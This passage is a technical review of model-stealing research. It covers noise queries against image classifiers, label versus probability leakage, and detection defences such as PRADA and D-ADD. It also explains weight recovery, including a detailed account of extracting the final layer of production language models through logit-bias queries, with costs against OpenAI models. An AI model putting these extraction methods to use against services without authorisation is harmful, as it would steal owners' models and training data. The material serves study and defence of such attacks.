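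The raw noise may even have been practically identical. Frank and Davis drew each colour from a normal distribution with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of that colour in the victim's training data. For red in CIFAR-10, these were 0.507 and 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1. Image classifiers usually rescale their inputs before the first layer:

$$x' = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}$$

After this step, Frank and Davis's noise has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Truong and colleagues used the same distribution, and their victim models took rescaled images as input. If the rescaling was the usual one for each colour, the two methods produce the same noise, except for values outside the normal pixel range.

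Most of the difference must then come from how Frank and Davis selected, altered and blended the images. Balancing and augmentation alone improved Nayak's copy by 53 points, nearly as much as the 59-point gap. Frank and Davis also trained four times as long as Truong's team, softened the victim's outputs with a higher temperature, and used a victim with a different architecture. Any of these could account for the rest.

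So 10% is a reasonable figure for plain noise on a deep CIFAR-10 victim model, and 69% is reasonable for noise that an attacker has sorted and reworked with great effort. The 87% that Raikwar and Mishra reached isn't comparable with either figure, because they switched the victim's batch normalisation into training mode.

The SVHN scores are harder to reconcile. Truong's copy, trained on noise, reached 84.1% accuracy, or 0.87 of the victim's. Kariyappa's team found a similar ratio of 0.82 with uniform noise. But Raikwar and Mishra's copy reached only 45.03%, a ratio of 0.48, with the victim in normal evaluation mode, though they too used noise with mean 0 and variance 1.

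None of these teams selected or augmented noise as Frank and Davis did, so that can't explain the difference. The copies' architectures may have suited the task to different degrees. Raikwar and Mishra used MobileNetV2, a compact network, while Truong's main experiments used an 18-layer ResNet. But the same compact network reached 92.93% on noise once the victim used current-batch averages, so it could learn the task. Truong's search over training settings may also explain the difference, since the 45.03% comes from a single run. The same formula can also produce noise of different contrast if two victims rescale their inputs differently.

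A more general reason may be that SVHN is close to the limit of where noise queries work. On CIFAR-10, a deep victim gives almost the same answer to every noise image, so no choice of temperature or architecture can recover the missing information. On SVHN, the answers still vary somewhat, so the result depends on how well the training procedure picks up that variation. This is a guess, but a small experiment could test it by training both kinds of copy on the answers of one SVHN victim, with the same range of settings. Until then, the two higher results make 45% look like the outlier.

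### Who would still need noise?

If public photographs work so much better, noise is useful only to an attacker who can't get suitable ones. Researchers disagree about how often that happens. Truong and colleagues argue that suitable images are often hardest to find for the most valuable models, because those models get their value from their owners' private data, and that collecting a good substitute may cost nearly as much as training a model from scratch. Atli and colleagues argue that an attacker can get plenty of unlabelled images from any domain through public datasets, search engines and data vendors, and that it is unrealistic to assume otherwise.

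The retina victim models are the best test of this argument, since the public photographs shared no classes with them. The ImageNet copy kept 82% of the victim's accuracy in Orekondy's experiment and 75% in Atli's repetition, where the copy scored 53.5% and the victim 71.1%. The loss is large enough to support Truong's point that specialised models are harder to copy with whatever images are available, but it doesn't show that noise would do better. In Frank and Davis's study, noise was useless on the finest distinctions, even where unrelated photographs worked well.

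The case for plain noise is weak for colour photographs, because an attacker can download ImageNet or, without an internet connection, draw shapes. Noise looks more competitive when the victim model is small and the images are simple, as with handwritten digits, or when the input isn't an image at all.

### Random words

The earlier result on copying BERT services with random text comes from *Thieves on Sesame Street* (2020), by Krishna, Tomar and colleagues. Krishna's team compared nonsense sequences of words with real passages from Wikipedia, and the real text generally trained better copies. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of model stealing, cites the paper among early extraction work.

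The gap was narrower than the one between static and photographs on a deep image classifier. This is likely because the copies started out pretrained and because BERT has learned a meaning for each random word. In that respect, random words are more like Dead Leaves images than independent pixels.

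## What must the victim's owner reveal or allow?

Noise queries work only if the victim's owner allows them. In Roberts and colleagues' experiment, the interface accepted any image of the right size and returned a full softmax output for each of the attacker's 600,000 images of static. An owner can return less information, charge more, or give false answers to noise images. Returning only labels can make plain noise almost useless, because a deep victim network tends to give nearly every noise image the same label, but it does little to stop an attacker who has photographs.

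### From hidden layers to a bare label

The table lists the main levels of access, from most to least informative, using the cat, dog and rabbit classifier from the start.

| What the owner returns | Answer for the example image |
|---|---|
| Internal features | Outputs of the hidden neurons |
| Logits | 2, 1, 0 |
| Full softmax output | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 |
| Softmax output, rounded | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 |
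| Top class and its probability | Cat, 0.665 |
| Label only | Cat |

Yavuz's copies of vision transformers and Shao's block-by-block copies needed the victim's internal features, which an ordinary prediction service does not reveal. Roberts and Nayak used softmax outputs, while Pal and Vo used only labels. Truong and colleagues wrote in 2020 that most prediction services returned probabilities because customers find them easier to interpret than logits. *D-ADD* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats both full probabilities and labels alone as realistic outputs.

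### Recovering logits from probabilities

An owner who returns probabilities instead of logits hides very little. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

$$\log p_k = z_k - \log\sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

The last term is the same for every class, so the log-probabilities are the logits shifted by an unknown constant. Subtracting their mean over the $K$ classes removes the constant:

$$\log p_k - \frac{1}{K}\sum_j \log p_j = z_k - \frac{1}{K}\sum_j z_j.$$

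In the animal example, the log-probabilities are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41, with a mean of −1.41. Subtracting the mean gives 1, 0 and −1. The true logits were 2, 1 and 0, so the differences between classes are right, but each value is too low by 1, the mean of the true logits.

Truong's team measured that mean in three real classifiers with different architectures and found it within 0.00002 of zero each time. The corrected values therefore had an average error of 0.00002 or less, compared with 3.9 to 5.0 for the uncorrected log-probabilities.

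Training probably keeps the mean this small. The slopes of the cross-entropy loss, $q_k - p_k$, sum to zero over the classes, so an ordinary training step raises some logits and lowers others by the same total. Weight decay, a common setting that steadily shrinks the weights, then removes whatever average the random starting weights had.

The correction matters only for some ways of training the copy. Truong's team minimised the sum of the absolute differences between the victim's logits and the copy's. Without the correction, the copy also has to learn a constant that changes from image to image. On CIFAR-10, the copy reached 88.1% accuracy with the correction and 73.2% without it, but on SVHN the gap was much smaller, at 95.2% and 94.4%. A trained generator made the queries in these tests, so they don't show how much the correction would help with noise queries. An attacker who trains the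 copy with cross-entropy doesn't need the correction, because softmax cancels the constant.

Rounding destroys information mainly when the victim is confident. Logits of 12, 5 and 0 give probabilities of 0.9991, 0.0009 and 0.000006. Rounded to two decimals, these become 1, 0 and 0, which is equivalent to a label, and the attacker can't take the logarithm of zero.

Victim models often give one class a high probability even when the input is noise. Shafran and colleagues sent uniformly random images to a CIFAR-10 victim, and its top probability was above 90% for 59% of them. Rounding the probabilities to one decimal would therefore erase much of the difference between the victim's outputs for different noise images. This is an inference, because the noise experiments compared only full probabilities and bare labels.

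### How much information a label carries

Frank and Davis's measure of class balance, without the division by $\log K$, gives the average information in a label. In bits, with $p_k$ as the share of queries that get label $k$, it is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k.$$

A label from ten classes carries the most information on average, $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits, when all ten classes are equally common. When Nayak's team sent uniform noise to their MNIST victim, the labels came fairly close to this maximum, averaging about 2.3 bits each.

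Their CIFAR-10 victim was very different. It put 49,971 of 50,000 noise images in one class and the other 29 in three more. If those 29 were spread evenly over the three classes, the calculation is

$$H = 0.99942 \times 0.00084 + 0.00058 \times 12.34 \approx 0.008 \text{ bits}.$$

All 50,000 labels together then carry about 400 bits, as much information as 120 labels spread evenly over the ten classes. Even 120 labeled real photographs would be too few to train a good CIFAR-10 classifier.

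A softmax output can vary even when the label doesn't, because the probabilities of the other classes can change. When the queries are noise, most of the usable information may lie in these small differences. Natural images usually get a variety of labels, so the labels alone contain much of the information needed to train the copy.

*Efficient Data-Free Model Stealing with Label Diversity* (2024) also links the variety of the queries to the accuracy of the copy. It compares the entropy of several query sets, including random noise, with the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 copies they produce, then presents an attack based on more diverse queries.

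### Scores help noise more than photographs

Shafran and colleagues measured how much worse an attack does when the owner returns only labels. The attacker had a small share of the victim's real CIFAR-10 training images and used other images for the rest of its 50,000 queries.

| Real images | Remaining queries | Copy, softmax output | Copy, labels only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Uniform noise | 47.24% | 26.43% | 20.81 |
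| 1% | House numbers (SVHN) | 75.33% | 68.14% | 7.19 |
| 10% | Uniform noise | 82.56% | 81.31% | 1.25 |

Withholding the scores lowered the copied model's accuracy almost three times as much with noise queries as with photographs of house numbers. With 10% real images, neither the scores nor the noise made much difference, and the real images alone gave 79.21% accuracy.

The labelled noise may even have hurt the copy that reached 26.43%. In a separate experiment by Mei and colleagues, a copy trained on 500 real CIFAR-10 images, the same 1%, and no noise reached 36.28% accuracy. The networks and training differed, so the comparison is rough, but 49,500 images of static with nearly identical labels could plausibly teach a copy to predict one class too often.

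When all the queries are natural images, a copy learns almost as well from the victim's labels as from its full probabilities. In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) attacked small networks that recognised digits and traffic signs. Using full probabilities instead of labels raised the copy's agreement with the victim by at most 3 points. Shafran and colleagues found that copies trained on real CIFAR-10 images learned about equally well, and equally fast, from the victim's probabilities, the victim's labels and the original human labels. They conclude that an attacker with enough real images gains little from the victim beyond getting those images labelled.

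Noise queries can sometimes extract a network even when the victim returns only labels. Vo's team copied an MNIST victim this way using uniform noise and a CIFAR-10 victim using hierarchical noise. Both kinds of noise probably drew a wider range of labels from those victims than plain static draws from a deep one.

Attacks that train a generator can also work when the victim returns only labels. *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (2022) notes that earlier attacks of this kind assumed softmax outputs, and proposes one that does not need them. Mei and colleagues ran it against a CIFAR-10 victim with 94.27% accuracy and got a copy with 89.01%. Truong's method, which used full softmax outputs, reached 91.12% on the same victim.

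Kariyappa and Qureshi (2020), in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, regard label-only access as a weak defence because many attacks need only the top class. This is fair for model stealing in general, but the main exception is attacking a deep victim with plain noise.

### Must the attacker know the architecture?

Roberts's attacker knew the victim's architecture, but this seems more a convenience than a requirement. According to Truong and colleagues, the attacker needs only a network with enough capacity and a general idea of what suits the task, such as a convolutional network for images. They used 18-layer networks to copy 34-layer victims. Raikwar and Mishra's copies, trained on noise, also worked with a different architecture from the victim's once the victim used averages from the current batch.

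Juuti's team tested mismatched architectures on MNIST, using victims and copies of one to five layers and queries that started from real digits. A copy at least as complex as its victim almost always did well. A simpler copy did worse, and sometimes additional queries lowered its agreement with the victim. An attacker who doesn't know the architecture can therefore reduce the risk of a poor copy by choosing a larger network.

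Matching the victim's architecture mattered much more for preparing further attacks. Juuti's team used each copy to look for small image changes that would also fool the victim. In 19 of 20 mismatched pairs, these changes fooled the victim less often than when the architectures matched.

The attacker also has to choose training settings. Juuti's team did this by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the transfer set to test the copy. This worked at least as well as knowing the victim's own settings, but the held-back examples were real images. With a transfer set of noise, cross-validation would only show which settings make the copy better at predicting the victim's answers to noise.

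### Budgets and prices

Cloud providers typically charge by the query, as Zhao and colleagues explain in their survey. Shafran's team treat an attack as worthwhile only if it costs less than building the dataset honestly:

$$n_a(p_a + c_a) < n(p + c)$$

The left side is the attacker's cost, which is the number of queries $n_a$ multiplied by the sum of the price per query $p_a$ and the cost $c_a$ of obtaining each input. The right side is the same calculation for the honest developer's $n$ labelled examples. With noise, $c_a$ is practically zero, so the attacker's cost depends almost entirely on the number of queries and their price.

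Measured against the 2,400 dollars for labelling CIFAR-10, the break-even prices for the earlier noise experiments differ enormously:

| Noise set | Queries | Break-even price per query |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts's main experiment | 600,000 | 0.4 cents |
| Balanced noise for Nayak's MNIST victim | 1.55 million | 0.15 cents |
| 6,000 "sneakers" from Roberts's Fashion MNIST victim | 300 million | 0.0008 cents |

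Even these prices make the attack look better than it is, because a noise copy is less accurate than a network trained on the honest dataset. Trying several training settings can also add queries, which Truong and colleagues left out of their reported budgets. They say their results can be sensitive to the settings.

Charging for queries protects a model only if the owner hosts it. If a classifier runs inside a phone or camera, the person holding the device may be able to query it for free. Noise queries are most practical in that situation, because an attacker can keep querying the device for as long as the extraction takes.

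### Why the victim's answers to noise matter

A noise attack also requires that the victim's outputs on noise reveal something about its outputs on real images. Shafran and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that separates two classes by a straight line, $y = \alpha x$. Real inputs have $x$ between 20 and 80, but an attacker can find $\alpha$ from points anywhere on the line, including outside that range.

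Now suppose the line bends at 20 and at 80, with a different slope and height outside that range. The classifier treats real inputs as before, but the attacker, who doesn't know where the real inputs lie, has to estimate five numbers instead of one. Adding another bend on each side raises this to nine. An owner can create the same difficulty by giving false answers to inputs that don't resemble real data.

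### PRADA's test on distances

Before giving false answers, an owner has to recognise suspicious queries. Juuti and colleagues designed PRADA to do this by looking at how a customer's queries relate to one another. For each new image $x_i$ that the victim assigns to class $c$, PRADA finds the distance to the nearest of the earlier images it has stored for that class, $G_c$:

$$d_{\min}(x_i) = \min_{x \in G_c} \lVert x_i - x \rVert$$

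Distances between randomly chosen points in a bounded space nearly follow a bell curve, and Juuti's team expected the same of ordinary customers' queries. An attacker who repeatedly alters the same images by fixed steps instead produces many nearly equal distances. Once PRADA has more than 100 distances, it discards extreme values and computes the Shapiro–Wilk statistic,

$$W = \frac{\big(\sum_i a_i d_{(i)}\big)^2}{\sum_i (d_i - \bar d)^2},$$

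where $d_{(i)}$ are the distances in increasing order, $\bar d$ is their mean, and the constants $a_i$ come from how sorted values from a bell curve should be spaced. $W$ is close to 1 for a bell curve, and PRADA raises an alarm if it falls below a chosen threshold.

On MNIST, with a threshold of 0.96, PRADA detected two attacks that alter real images, one after 120 queries and the other after 130, with no false alarms. The traffic-sign victim was harder to protect. At the strictest threshold tested, PRADA caught all the attacks but also raised many false alarms for a simulated car that sent successive photographs of the same sign.

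PRADA offers little protection against noise, because Juuti's team counted uniformly random images as honest traffic. They used these images to check that PRADA didn't depend on a particular kind of image, and the images caused no false alarms at the thresholds they chose for MNIST. One of the attacks they tested begins with random images and later searches for the victim's decision boundaries. On MNIST, PRADA detected this attack only after 5,560 queries, shortly after the attack stopped sending random images.

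The delay didn't worry Juuti's team because the copy learned so slowly. Even after 102,400 queries, its agreement with the victim on real digits was only 6.3% by their measure. But other groups have copied small MNIST networks with noise alone, so an owner can't assume that random queries are harmless.

### Misleading answers and what they cost

Kariyappa and Qureshi's method, Adaptive Misinformation, uses a detector to estimate, separately for each image, whether it comes from outside the victim's usual data. The simplest detector uses the highest class probability, which tends to be high for real test images and lower for an attacker's. The more suspicious an image looks, the more the system shifts from the victim's answer to that of a second network trained to give wrong answers.

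Kariyappa and Qureshi's defence reduced the copies' accuracy by up to 40%, while accuracy for honest users fell by less than 0.5%. On a task with 17 kinds of flower, the copy reached only 14.3%, compared with 63.6% under an earlier defence that left the owner's model about equally accurate. The attackers queried the model with photographs and altered real images, not noise. The defence also changes the returned probabilities, so Kariyappa and Qureshi advise against it where customers rely on confidence scores.

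A detector based on confidence can miss noise queries, because a victim model can classify noise with high confidence. With a threshold of 90%, such a detector would accept 59% of uniformly random images as real for the CIFAR-10 victim that Shafran and colleagues studied. Raising the softmax temperature from 1 to 2 reduced this to 0.00001%.

The temperature helps because it separates moderately confident answers from extremely confident ones. Suppose one of ten classes has a probability of 95% and the other nine share the rest equally. At a temperature of 2, the 95% falls to 59%, but a top probability of 99.99%, which a clear photograph might get, falls only to 97%.

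The victim is also only moderately confident about some photographs of real objects, so honest customers get some false answers. Shafran's team combined the victim with a source of consistent but false answers and measured how this affected results on the victim's normal test images.

| Temperature | Threshold | Noise answered truthfully | Real images answered falsely | Victim's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
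| – | None | 100% | 0% | 95.5% |
| 1 | 90% | 59% | 4.7% | 93.2% |
| 2 | 90% | 0.00001% | 15.9% | 84.1% |

Blocking nearly all the noise in this way lowers accuracy by 11 points, which few paying customers would accept. A threshold of 75% at the same temperature lowers it by only 4 points, though the paper doesn't report how much noise would then pass. Shafran's team built this system to measure how much attackers depend on the victim's answers to unfamiliar inputs, not as a finished defence. Attackers did depend on those answers, since when the system gave false ones, adding other queries to a few real images often helped little and sometimes worked worse than using the real images alone.

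### Judging an account instead of an image

Mei and colleagues reduce the cost to honest users by judging a short run of queries together. Their defence, D-ADD, keeps the victim's internal features for the latest 16 or 32 queries from each account. It groups them by predicted class and compares each group's mean $\mu_c^a$ and covariance $\Sigma_c^a$ with those of the training images in that class, $\mu_c^r$ and $\Sigma_c^r$:

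$$d_c = \lVert \mu_c^r - \mu_c^a \rVert^2 + \operatorname{tr}\Big[\Sigma_c^r + \Sigma_c^a - 2\big(\Sigma_c^r \Sigma_c^a\big)^{1/2}\Big]$$

The first term is large if the account's features are centred in the wrong place, and the second is large if they are spread out differently. D-ADD averages $d_c$ over the classes, weighted by the number of queries in each, and returns a random label if the average is too high. Before the comparison, it moves each query's features slightly towards the centres of the classes they resemble, so that ordinary differences in background or resolution don't trigger a random label.

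The table shows the share of attack queries that each detector missed when set to accept 95% of honest ones.

| Victim | Honest queries | Attack queries | Confidence | PRADA | D-ADD's detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | MNIST | Clothes | 5.26% | 95.64% | 0.00% |
| MNIST | Digits from another collection | Clothes | 56.81% | 100.00% | 1.99% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 34.46% | 95.52% | 0.03% |
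| CIFAR-10 | Similar photographs from another collection | CIFAR-100 | 57.80% | 49.20% | 5.69% |

D-ADD cut the accuracy of CIFAR-10 copies made by attacks with a trained generator from 91.12% to 10.49% when the victim returned softmax outputs, and from 89.01% to 10.24% when it returned labels. The victim's own accuracy stayed at 94.27% on CIFAR-10 and fell from 99.25% to 98.97% on MNIST. Mei's team measured the victim's accuracy on test images from its own dataset, so it could fall more for customers with less typical images.

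They didn't test plain noise, but it should be easier to detect than the photographs in the table. Vo's team found that the features of static form a tight, distant cluster, which would raise both terms of the distance.

Defences of this kind depend on analysing an attacker's queries together. Mei and colleagues acknowledge the threat of attackers spreading queries over many accounts, but think D-ADD's short window makes it less vulnerable than PRADA. Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, are more pessimistic about both defences, and cite Anthropic's report of large campaigns that used many accounts to copy capabilities such as reasoning and coding.

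Diao and colleagues propose a defence for models that generate text or images, whose answers depend partly on random numbers. The owner uses matching random numbers when different accounts send similar requests, so an attacker who adds accounts gets related answers that contain less new information. Each customer still gets answers of the usual quality and variety. An ordinary image classifier gives the same answer to the same image every time, so it has no randomness to coordinate.

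The owner of a classifier could instead inspect each image's pixels. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be nearly equal, but in a 28-by-28 image of independent static, the correlation between horizontal neighbours is usually within 0.07 of zero. Checking this correlation would need no account history and should rarely affect honest customers. But it would stop only the simplest noise, because Ising noise and hierarchical noise have correlated pixels.

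## Can random queries recover the weights themselves?

Recovering a victim's weights is harder than copying its behaviour, and how closely random queries can recover them depends mainly on the number of hidden layers. If the victim has no hidden layers, a few hundred images of static are enough to solve for everything that affects its answers. Random queries have also recovered the weights of some very small networks with hidden layers, but theory suggests that no efficient method works on all large ones.

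### What no query can reveal

Take a network with two inputs, two ReLU neurons and one output:

$$f(x) = 3\,\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + 2\,\text{ReLU}(x_1 + 2x_2)$$

For the input (0.8, 0.3), the neurons output 0.5 and 1.4, so the network outputs 3 × 0.5 + 2 × 1.4 = 4.3. Here are three sets of weights that compute this function:

| Version | Neuron A, incoming | A, outgoing | Neuron B, incoming | B, outgoing | Output for (0.8, 0.3) |
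|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, −1 | 3 | 1, 2 | 2 | 1.5 + 2.8 = 4.3 |
| Reordered | 1, 2 | 2 | 1, −1 | 3 | 2.8 + 1.5 = 4.3 |
| Rescaled | 2, −2 | 1.5 | 0.5, 1 | 4 | 1.5 + 2.8 = 4.3 |

The three versions give the same output on every possible input, so no query can distinguish them. Reordering the neurons only changes the order of a sum, and rescaling leaves the output unchanged because $\text{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\text{ReLU}(z)$ for any positive $c$. A layer of 128 neurons has about $4 \times 10^{215}$ equivalent orders.

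The direction of a ReLU neuron can also be ambiguous, because $\text{ReLU}(z) = z + \text{ReLU}(-z)$. A copy may contain a neuron with the signs of all its incoming weights and its bias flipped, as long as other neurons supply the missing linear term $z$.

Some weights don't affect the network's output on any valid input. If pixels lie between 0 and 1, a neuron that computes $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 3)$ is never active, so its outgoing weight could be anything.

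### Exact recovery without hidden layers

In softmax regression, the simplest classifier with a softmax output, each logit is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a bias: $z_k = w_k \cdot x + b_k$. With 784 pixels and ten classes, it has 7,850 parameters. The probabilities depend on the weights in a complicated way, but the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities does not:

$$\log\frac{p_k}{p_{10}} = (w_k - w_{10})\cdot x + (b_k - b_{10})$$

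This is a linear equation in the parameter differences. For example, with one pixel and two classes, suppose the log-ratio is 0.1 when the pixel is 0.2 and 1.1 when it is 0.7. The weight difference is then 1.0 ÷ 0.5 = 2, and the bias difference is 0.1 − 2 × 0.2 = −0.3.

With 784 pixels, each of the first nine classes has 785 unknown differences from the tenth, one for each weight and one for the bias. Every query gives one equation for each of the nine classes, so 785 queries determine all 9 × 785 = 7,065 differences. The only requirement is that the 785 lists of pixel values, each with a 1 added for the bias, are linearly independent. The other 785 parameters stay unknown because adding the same weights and bias to every class doesn't change the probabilities.

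Noise images work better for this attack than real digits do. A set of 785 half-black, half-white noise images is almost certain to be in general position. A set of handwritten digits is not, because the corner pixels are black in nearly every image, so the model's outputs on those images reveal almost nothing about the weights attached to those pixels.

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, tested the two-class version, which needs one more query than the model has inputs. Their attack took 41 random queries on average and 113 at most. The copies' probabilities differed from the original models' by less than one part in a billion. At Google's prices at the time, an attack would have cost under ten cents.

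For more than two classes, Tramèr's team treated the equations as non-linear and solved them by minimising a loss, which took about one query per parameter. A five-class softmax model with 105 inputs has 530 parameters, and 530 queries gave perfect agreement. With log-ratios, 106 queries would be enough if the service returns precise probabilities.

The recovered parameters can also expose training data. Tramèr and colleagues used 41,216 queries to copy a softmax regression that recognised the faces of 40 people and had 412,160 parameters. They then used the copy to reconstruct recognisable images of all 40 faces. Doing this by querying the victim model directly would have taken about 20 times as many queries.

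### The last layer of a language model

The final step of a language model is also linear. The model turns a prompt into a hidden state, which is a list of $h$ numbers, and multiplies it by a matrix $W$ to get one logit for each token in its vocabulary. An attacker can't solve for $W$ as before, because the hidden states are secret, but can instead exploit the fact that the vocabulary is usually much larger than $h$.

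Suppose a model has four tokens and a hidden width of 2. One prompt gives logits of (1, 0, 1, 2) and another gives (0, 1, 1, −1). The logits for any other prompt must be a combination of these two lists. A third prompt might give (2, 3, 5, 1), which is twice the first list plus three times the second. The answers span only two dimensions however many prompts the attacker sends, so the attacker can conclude that the hidden width is 2.

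Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) turned this into an attack in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. They sent more than $h$ random prompts and put the logits for each prompt in a column of a matrix $Q$. If the columns of $H$ are the corresponding hidden states, then $Q = WH$, so $Q$ has at most $h$ linearly independent columns. It has exactly $h$ if the prompts produce varied enough hidden states.

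In practice, rounding errors make every column slightly independent of the others. Carlini's team therefore used a singular value decomposition,

$$Q = U\Sigma V^\top,$$

in which the singular values on the diagonal of $\Sigma$ measure how strongly the answers vary in each of a set of perpendicular directions. Real directions have large values and rounding errors have tiny ones, so the hidden width is the position of the steepest drop. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the number of large singular values grew with each new prompt until it reached 2,048 and then stopped.

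The attack estimated the number of dimensions to within one for five of six open models. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it found 757 instead of 768 because the missing directions were so weak that they disappeared at the model's usual numerical precision.

The same decomposition also recovers the layer's weights, up to a linear transformation. Since $WHV = U\Sigma$, the matrix $U\Sigma$ equals $WG$, where $G = HV$ is an unknown invertible $h \times h$ matrix. The attacker thus gets every row of $W$ multiplied by the same $G$. Queries can't remove this ambiguity completely, because rotating the hidden state in the earlier layers and undoing the rotation in $W$ would leave every output unchanged.

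For LLaMA-7B, $W$ has about 131 million entries (32,000 × 4,096), while $G$ has 16.8 million. To check the attack, Carlini and colleagues found the $G$ that best aligned the recovered layer with the true one. After alignment, the typical error per weight was 0.00008, compared with 0.02 for a randomly initialised layer.

Commercial services did not return complete lists of logits. OpenAI's interface gave the log-probabilities of the five likeliest tokens and let customers add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens. An attacker could add a large bias $B$ to four tokens, which pushed them into the top five alongside the model's usual favourite, token $R$. If $y_i$ and $y_R$ are the returned log-probabilities, then

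$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B.$$

Repeating this for other groups of four tokens reveals all the logits up to a shared constant. The costs in dollars on OpenAI's models were as follows:

| Model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | 1 | 4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | 2 | 12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 2 | 12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | 200 | 2,000 (estimate) |
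| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | 800 | 8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI had approved the experiment and confirmed that all five widths were correct, but it asked the researchers not to publish the two GPT-3.5 widths. The researchers did not extract the last-layer weights of the newer models, so they give only estimated costs for doing so.

OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Even if the probabilities are hidden, an attacker who can still bias tokens can raise a token's bias until the model outputs it. The bias needed reveals how far the token's logit was below the highest one. The best version of this attack took 3.7 queries per logit. Finlayson, Swayamdipta and Ren discovered the same leak independently in 2024.

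Carlini and colleagues also used the logits to identify the type of normalisation a model applies before its last layer. Layer normalisation centres the hidden state, which removes one dimension. Subtracting the average logits over all prompts reveals the missing dimension, and this test worked on ada and babbage. But the team saw no obvious way to reach earlier layers, because they are not linear.

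The attack doesn't work on small image classifiers. The victim model used by Roberts and colleagues had 128 neurons before its ten outputs, so its logits could span at most ten dimensions. A classifier with 1,000 classes and 512 features before the last layer would be vulnerable in principle, but the queries would have to vary those features in all 512 directions, and random noise may not do that on a deep network.

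### Why counting equations is not enough

The classifier that Roberts's team attacked came from an example in Keras, a popular programming library. Its size follows from its layers:

| Layer | Parameters |
|---|---|
| 32 filters, 3 by 3 pixels | 320 |
| 64 filters, 3 by 3 pixels, over 32 channels | 18,496 |
| 128 fully connected neurons | 1,179,776 |
| 10 outputs | 1,290 |
| Total | 1,199,882 |

The attacker received ten probabilities for each of 600,000 images. The ten probabilities sum to one, so each answer contains nine independent numbers, for a total of 5.4 million, or 4.5 per parameter. Each number gives one equation in the parameters. If these equations were linear and independent, there would be far more than enough to solve for every parameter.

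The attack still can't have recovered the weights exactly. A copy with the victim's weights, in any order and at any scale, would have had the victim's accuracy of 99.03%, but the MNIST copy reached only 95.93%. Some of its filters may have come close to the victim's, but Roberts and colleagues reported only accuracy. Comparing the weights would have required matching up the neurons first, since two networks trained from different starting weights rarely have corresponding neurons in the same order.

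The count is misleading partly because many equations can contain the same information. Suppose a neuron adds up all 784 pixels and outputs the amount by which the total exceeds a threshold of 500, which the attacker doesn't know. Half-and-half static has 392 white pixels on average, with a standard deviation of 14, so even 600,000 such images would almost certainly all produce zero. The attacker would have 600,000 equations for one unknown but learn only that the threshold is above roughly 460. A single image with 557 white pixels would produce 57 and reveal the threshold. Roberts's sweep over different brightness levels includes many images like that, but a deep network has many thresholds, and most depend on patterns more specific than brightness.

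Even if the equations have only one solution, the attacker still has to find it. The loss for softmax regression, with a small penalty on large weights, has a single lowest point, and training moves steadily towards it. Hidden layers create other low points where training can get stuck.

Tramèr and colleagues ran into this problem with a network of 20 hidden neurons and 2,225 parameters. It used census records to sort people into five classes. The table shows how often the copy agreed with the original network after different numbers of random queries.

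| Queries | Queries per parameter | Agreement on test data | Agreement on uniform random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,112 | 0.5 | 98.17% | 94.32% |
| 2,225 | 1 | 98.68% | 97.23% |
| 4,450 | 2 | 99.89% | 99.82% |
| 11,125 | 5 | 99.96% | 99.99% |

Unlike in softmax regression, one query per parameter did not give a perfect copy, although each answer contained four independent numbers. Five queries per parameter came very close to copying the function perfectly, but the team did not check whether the copy had the victim's weights.

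### Random inputs in learning theory

Theorists have studied a simpler version of the problem, in which the learner sees pairs $(x, f(x))$. Here $f$ is an unknown ReLU network, and the $d$ entries of $x$ are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The goal is to find a function $\hat f$ with a small average squared error on new inputs from that distribution. An algorithm is efficient if its running time is at most polynomial in $d$, the size of the network and the inverse of the allowed error. Learning the function would not necessarily reveal the weights. But anyone who has the weights can compute the function, so if learning the function is hard, recovering the weights must be hard too.

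Normally distributed inputs can help the learner, because their exact distribution is known. For a ReLU neuron with weights $w$ and no bias, the average of $\text{ReLU}(w \cdot x)\,x$ over all inputs is exactly $w/2$. In the two-neuron network from the start of this section, the average of $f(x)\,x$ is therefore

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[3\,(1, -1) + 2\,(1, 2)\big] = (2.5,\ 0.5).$$

This gives the learner only a combination of the two neurons' weights. Averages that involve products of several inputs give other combinations, which some algorithms use to separate the neurons if their weight vectors are linearly independent. An attacker with photographs can't use these formulas directly, because nobody knows the exact distribution of photographs.

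Most positive results are for networks with one hidden layer, and the efficient algorithms all require the weights to be restricted in some way. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022) proved in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* that, if a certain cryptographic problem is hard, no efficient algorithm can learn every polynomial-size network with two hidden layers to a small enough error.

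That problem is *learning with rounding*. Someone picks a secret list of whole numbers, multiplies it by random lists, keeps the remainder after division by $q$, and rounds the result. With $q = 100$ and the secret (37, 58), the random list (12, 45) gives 37 × 12 + 58 × 45 = 3,054. The remainder is 54, which becomes 5 after rounding to the nearest ten and dropping the zero. Without the rounding, a few answers would usually reveal the secret through simple algebra. The solver has to tell the rounded answers apart from random numbers. The theorem assumes this is impossible even in quasi-polynomial time, which grows slightly faster than any polynomial, when $q$ is polynomial in the length of the secret.

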